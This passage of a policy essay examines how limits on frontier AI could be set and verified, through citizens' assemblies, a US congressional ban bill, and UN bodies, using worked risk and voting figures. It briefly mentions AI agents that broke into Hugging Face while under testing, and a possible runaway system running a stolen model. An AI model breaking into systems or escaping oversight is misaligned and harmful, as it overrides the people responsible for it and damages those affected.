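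Rules about how people use AI are harder to verify than rules about training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, not trained, so counting training computations would not have revealed the attack. Someone would have had to read the agents' messages. The methods of Baker and colleagues cover work that occupies thousands of chips for months, but a criminal or a runaway system might need only a few chips to run a stolen model.

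Military rules are the hardest case. Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of AI-enabled weapons as very hard to verify today and expect only limited progress after five years of effort. A drone is small and mobile, and its owner has strong reasons to keep its software secret. A military could also pass an inspection and then quickly change the software.

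## Citizens' assemblies, legislatures and the United Nations

Inspectors can't check compliance with a limit until someone sets one. So far, AI companies and two governments have done most of the talking about where to set limits. Altman has said that OpenAI believes "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026) quotes him in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* and objects that nobody elected him to make that choice.

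The residents downwind of the factory could say the same of its owner. They usually take the decision to a body that is accountable to everyone the smoke reaches, such as a town council, or a national parliament if the smoke drifts further. We can call this move, first to national bodies and then to international ones, "democratic escalation". A public authority can also bind people who would never agree to a deal, which no group of partners can do.

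### Why it matters who decides

A body that answers to more people has reason to accept more expensive precautions. In the earlier example of a precaution worth 100 to the world, the American and Chinese governments would together pay no more than about 20. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so if Congress cared only about Americans, it would pay no more than about 4. A body that answered to everyone would pay up to 100, but no such body can raise the money.

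Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, develops a related argument in *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, even if they get nothing from it. Lowering the risk of extinction is partly a moral public good, because people may care about future generations as well as their own survival.

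In Forethought's example, ten billion people have $10,000 each. Once they have met their basic needs, another dollar spent on their own projects is worth 0.025 to them. A dollar spent on the shared good is worth only 5 × 10⁻¹² to each person, so nobody acting alone would give anything. But if everyone gives a dollar, each person gets 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, which is twice what the dollar was worth to them privately, so they would all vote for a tax to fund the shared good.

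| Who controls the $100 trillion | Spending on the shared good |
|---|---|
| One person | Nothing |
| Ten billion people, each deciding alone | Nothing |
| Ten billion people who can tax themselves | $99 trillion |

The single owner gives nothing because nobody else can match his contribution. Forethought concludes that shared goods are most likely to be funded where power is widely spread but a government can tax people for the ones they vote for. Its researchers had hoped that voluntary contracts could replace the tax, but they found, as Dixit and Olson had, that the free-rider problem is surprisingly hard to escape.

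Frontier AI currently resembles the first two rows of the table. A few executives make the main decisions inside the companies, and the world's nearly 200 states have no common power to tax. A limit on AI training is a prohibition, but it works similarly to a tax because it makes everyone contribute at once.

The result depends on people's preferences. If they gave a fixed share of their income to moral causes, a tax that made each dollar achieve more would not make them want to spend more. Under some other assumptions, spreading wealth more widely even reduces spending on the shared good. Forethought is also mainly concerned with how people might divide up distant galaxies, so its figures do not indicate how today's voters would treat AI.

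### A witness that both sides could believe

A citizens' assembly is a group of people selected at random to reflect the wider population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. DemNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* reports that more than 1,000 such assemblies and juries have taken place, and that they produce well-reasoned advice and make opinions less polarised but are slow and expensive.

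The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, argued for this method with Andrew Sorota in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Landemore and Tang (2026) applied it to the speed of AI development in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published eleven days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. They described two nested collective action problems, the race between companies and the race between the United States and China. American companies and officials argue against rules at home on the grounds that China might win if they slowed down.

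Landemore and Tang think that both races are stag hunts, so the players need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires a way to check what the others do and a witness that every side believes. Evaluators whom the companies engage to apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

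An evaluator's independence can affect whether a company slows down. In the earlier example, a clean report from an independent evaluator made a company 83 per cent sure of its rival, while one from a captured evaluator made it 56 per cent sure. A company that thought the evaluator equally likely to be either would be 67 per cent sure, only just enough for it to slow down. Any further doubt about the evaluator would restart the race.

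But an assembly cannot inspect a training run, so its members would have to rely on inspectors. They could make a report more credible but could not find a violation the inspectors had missed. Companies could not pick agreeable members, though they might influence whoever chose the expert witnesses and wrote the briefing papers. Assurance that all its rivals had slowed down would also not stop a developer that would rather race anyway.

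### Choosing the members and their task

The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly tried to select a group that resembled humanity. They chose 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, asked local groups to recruit candidates near each one, and drew 100 members by lot. A group of 100 that matched the world's population would include about 18 people from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. If 60 per cent of the world's adults favoured a limit on AI, there would be a less than 2 per cent chance that fewer than half the members of a random group of 100 favoured it. Real assemblies are less representative than a random sample, because people who accept the invitation may differ from those who refuse.

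Members from China, and from other countries that punish dissent, might not feel free to speak. A secret ballot would protect their votes but not what they said in discussion. The Chinese government could also stop organisers from recruiting there at all, and an assembly without Chinese members would have little chance of reassuring China. The American government might object that only four of the hundred members were American. The two governments that most need to believe the assembly could therefore think it biased, even if a political theorist would consider it neutral.

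A representative assembly would give the decision a better claim to legitimacy, but it might not want to slow down either. Landemore's August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* contrasts a Western emphasis on precaution and privacy with the greater emphasis on development in Africa and India. People who lack a doctor and expect AI to provide medical care may accept more risk than people who already have one.

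*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies can develop norms of safety and responsibility but should not diagnose technical failures, which takes specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. Assemblies are also poorly suited to emergencies, when someone may have to act quickly. The agents in July did their damage at Hugging Face in three days. An assembly could instead decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable, and a regulator could then stop any model it judges to exceed that level.

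Even that may take too long, so Landemore's August essay proposes starting with a faster method. AI models would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology and draft a statement of principles within months. People from around the world would then debate the draft online. National assemblies would follow over several years. Finally, a global assembly, with the UN as its natural convener, could change or replace the earlier versions. Anthropic has shown that the first stage can be quick: its AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in a week.

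However, the first stage would run on the platforms of the companies whose conduct is in question, although the September proposal requires independence from them. Landemore herself cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 AI models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. A summary written by such a model might reflect the model's values as well as the public's. Independent researchers would at least need the original answers to check the summary.

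An American proposal for a smaller body has a similar weakness. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* describes a council of 100 people from across the country who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would select three "constitutions", the written principles that guide a model's behaviour, but would not draft any themselves. AI experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, and frontier developers would submit some of the constitutions. If every developer submitted principles that allowed rapid development, the council could not choose slower ones.

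### What happened to earlier assemblies' advice

The closest precedent for lay people ruling on a dangerous technology is from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976, the year after scientists met at Asilomar, residents argued over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts how the city set up a review board that included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board recommended safeguards much like those the scientists had proposed, and the city wrote them into law in 1977.

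The members had not been drawn by lot, but they showed that non-specialists could master the evidence. Observer also credits the clear rules with making Cambridge a centre of biotechnology, though Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies anyway. The city could make the rules binding because the laboratories were inside its borders, but it could not have stopped the same experiment in another town.

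Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. But in 2024 voters rejected two amendments on family and care that were based on another assembly's recommendations, after the government had changed the wording. Both results had an authority that the assemblies lacked, because the whole electorate could vote.

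The main warning comes from France, where President Emmanuel Macron promised 150 randomly chosen citizens that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter". They produced 149 in 2020. He rejected three immediately, and his government later weakened or dropped many others. One proposal was to pause the rollout of 5G mobile networks until researchers had assessed their effects on health and the climate, but the government sold the radio frequencies a few months later. The members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their work.

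AI companies have run similar exercises, but in forms that are easy to ignore. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model, and Landemore reports that the resulting model was less biased than the standard one in some areas. Yet a small internal team, with a few outside experts, wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. OpenAI chose ten teams from almost 1,000 applicants to experiment with public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never came close to what the company's reach could support.

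Politicians have little to fear from an assembly's members once it ends. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* objects to the emphasis on random selection and deliberation, and argues for studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Parties, unions and campaign groups can punish a government at the next election, which the 150 French citizens could not do. An assembly on AI would therefore have more influence if a parliament promised in advance to vote on its recommendations by a fixed date.

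No such promise exists at the global level. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) describe a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that its founders launched in September 2024 with the backing of Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. The founders planned to start its deliberations on AI in early 2026. A related campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, is calling on the UN to build such deliberation into its own talks.

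### A ban in Congress

Legislatures can turn public concern into law without waiting for a citizens' assembly. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the United States had comprehensive federal regulations. When Amodei later outlined a slower approach to development, Casar dismissed it as insufficient and called again for the ban.

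The bill's permanent ban would need a test that regulators can apply before a developer finishes a forbidden system, and nobody has a reliable one. Its pause would be easier to enforce, for example through a limit on computing power. Companies can now carry on when politicians cannot agree, but under the bill deadlock would prolong the pause, which would give companies a reason to support workable rules.

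Most Americans say they want slower AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls worded the question differently, which may explain part of the range. A Wall Street Journal poll cited by Austin found that 63 per cent favoured a pause in both AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Some of them may have been concerned about electricity bills rather than superintelligence.

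Public opinion has limited force because pressing for a law is itself a public good. Each voter gains only a little from the extra safety and can leave the campaigning to others, while a few companies have billions at stake. The British think tank Chatham House reports that by 2025 the digital industry was spending $175 million a year on lobbying in Brussels alone. Elections partly overcome this problem, since voting takes little effort, but only if the issue influences how people vote. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against the Republicans in November 2026.

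The Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. A bill can pass the House by a simple majority but usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Trump could then veto it. The table assumes every Democrat would vote for the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 of 44 |
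| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 40 of at most 185 |

Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach, because some Republican senators, such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy, also want Congress to act. He doubts that Congress would override a veto without first weakening the bill until it was of little use. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari as saying that a pause and a ban "can't wait until 2027", when the new Congress meets.

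Congress can still act while the threat of a veto remains. Wiblin suggests passing measures that both parties like, such as protection for whistleblowers or a duty to secure models against theft. Members could add money for the federal testing centre CAISI to a budget or defence bill that the president would find hard to reject. Senators could reject nominees for AI-related posts, and committees could question company staff under oath about what they are training and which safety tests they have not published. Hearings would give the public some of the information that Australia had to wait for OpenAI to volunteer. None of these measures would limit the pace of development.

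Wiblin expects that winning over Trump or two-thirds of Congress would take another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face break-in. Many of the legislators involved would then know little about AI, and an angry public might want the companies punished. He therefore wants experts to draft good laws now, while they have time to think. He also wants California to act in the meantime, since many leading developers are headquartered there.

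### What one country's law can do

An American law could bind every developer in the United States, but its benefit to the rest of the world would depend on developers elsewhere. In the earlier example, ten developers each had a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for a combined risk of 18.3 per cent. Suppose six of the ten are American.

| Effect of the American law | Combined risk in a year |
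|---|---|
| No law | 18.3% |
| Six American developers halve their risk | 13.2% |
| Six stop, and the four others carry on as before | 7.8% |
| Six stop, and the four others hurry, raising their risk to 5% each | 18.5% |

Stopping at home would therefore reduce the danger a great deal unless foreign developers responded by more than doubling the risk they create. They might do so if researchers and investors moved abroad, or if they came to believe they could take a lead that had seemed out of reach. American control over chips makes this less likely for a few years. A law would also make American promises of restraint more credible in talks with China, because the president could show that American companies had to comply. Congress could add a limit that tightened automatically once China adopted the same one.

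The US Congress could limit how OpenAI trains models in California. Other national legislatures have much less influence, and Australians cannot vote for members of Congress. Even if an American law were made perfectly democratically, about 96 per cent of the people at risk would have no say in it.

### What the United Nations may decide

The United Nations includes nearly every country. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces the UN's work on AI from an advisory body in 2023 to the scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance that the General Assembly created in August 2025.

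| UN body | What it does | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assesses the evidence | Nobody |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Brings governments and others together to talk | Nobody |
| General Assembly | Passes resolutions by vote | Nobody, outside the UN's own affairs |
| Security Council | Responds to threats to international peace | Every member state, if no permanent member uses its veto |

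The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, and the panel presented its first report. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that governments can review and perhaps strengthen them only in 2027 or 2028. Governments can propose a resolution in the General Assembly at any time, but states may ignore it.

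Landemore hopes that a global AI constitution would gain force gradually, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners still invoke. She adds that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. That would put pressure on countries that have to import chips, but the United States controls much of the supply, so it would lose little by refusing, and other governments could not carry out the threat without its help.

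The Security Council has more power than the other UN bodies. In 2004 it required every country, including those that had never joined the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to pass laws to keep those weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could in principle order every country to register its large AI data centres. But the United States and China are permanent members with vetoes, so the Council could not bind either of them against its will, though it could impose a rule they both wanted on other countries.

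Altman and Amodei briefed the Council on 23 September 2026. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* complains that, apart from member states' representatives, the only speaker from outside the industry was Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel. No one from civil society or the Global South spoke. This is a mild form of capture. The companies know the most about their models, so diplomats invite them to explain the danger, while the people who would suffer from it are absent.

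Public bodies need their own experts to avoid this dependence, and few can afford them. According to Chatham House, Britain set aside £100 million over two years for its AI Safety Institute, less than the major companies spend in a week. Chatham House adds that UN institutions lack speed, technical skill and enforcement powers, and that their habit of seeking consensus tends to produce the weakest text everyone can accept. Countries can avoid that last problem by agreeing on a voting rule beforehand, as they did with the two-thirds rule in the ozone treaty.

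Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, suggests to Stokel-Walker that the UN concentrate on detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. This would be useful even if the UN could not enforce rules, because a country in Australia's position could learn of a breach from someone other than the company responsible. It would also require much less from the United States, whose support Oweke thinks the UN would need for anything beyond frank discussion.

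IPS Journal reports that Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. It points out that governments can create agencies quickly when they want to, as they did with the International Energy Agency after the 1973 oil shock.

Chatham House thinks lasting rules for AI may likewise come only after a crisis. The energy agency took about a year to set up, and its founders were trying to manage shortages of a familiar fuel. If an AI agency took as long, and open models still trailed the best ones by about three months, anyone could download a model with the ability that caused the crisis well before the agency opened. Governments that had already agreed on the agency's powers and voting rules could start work much sooner.
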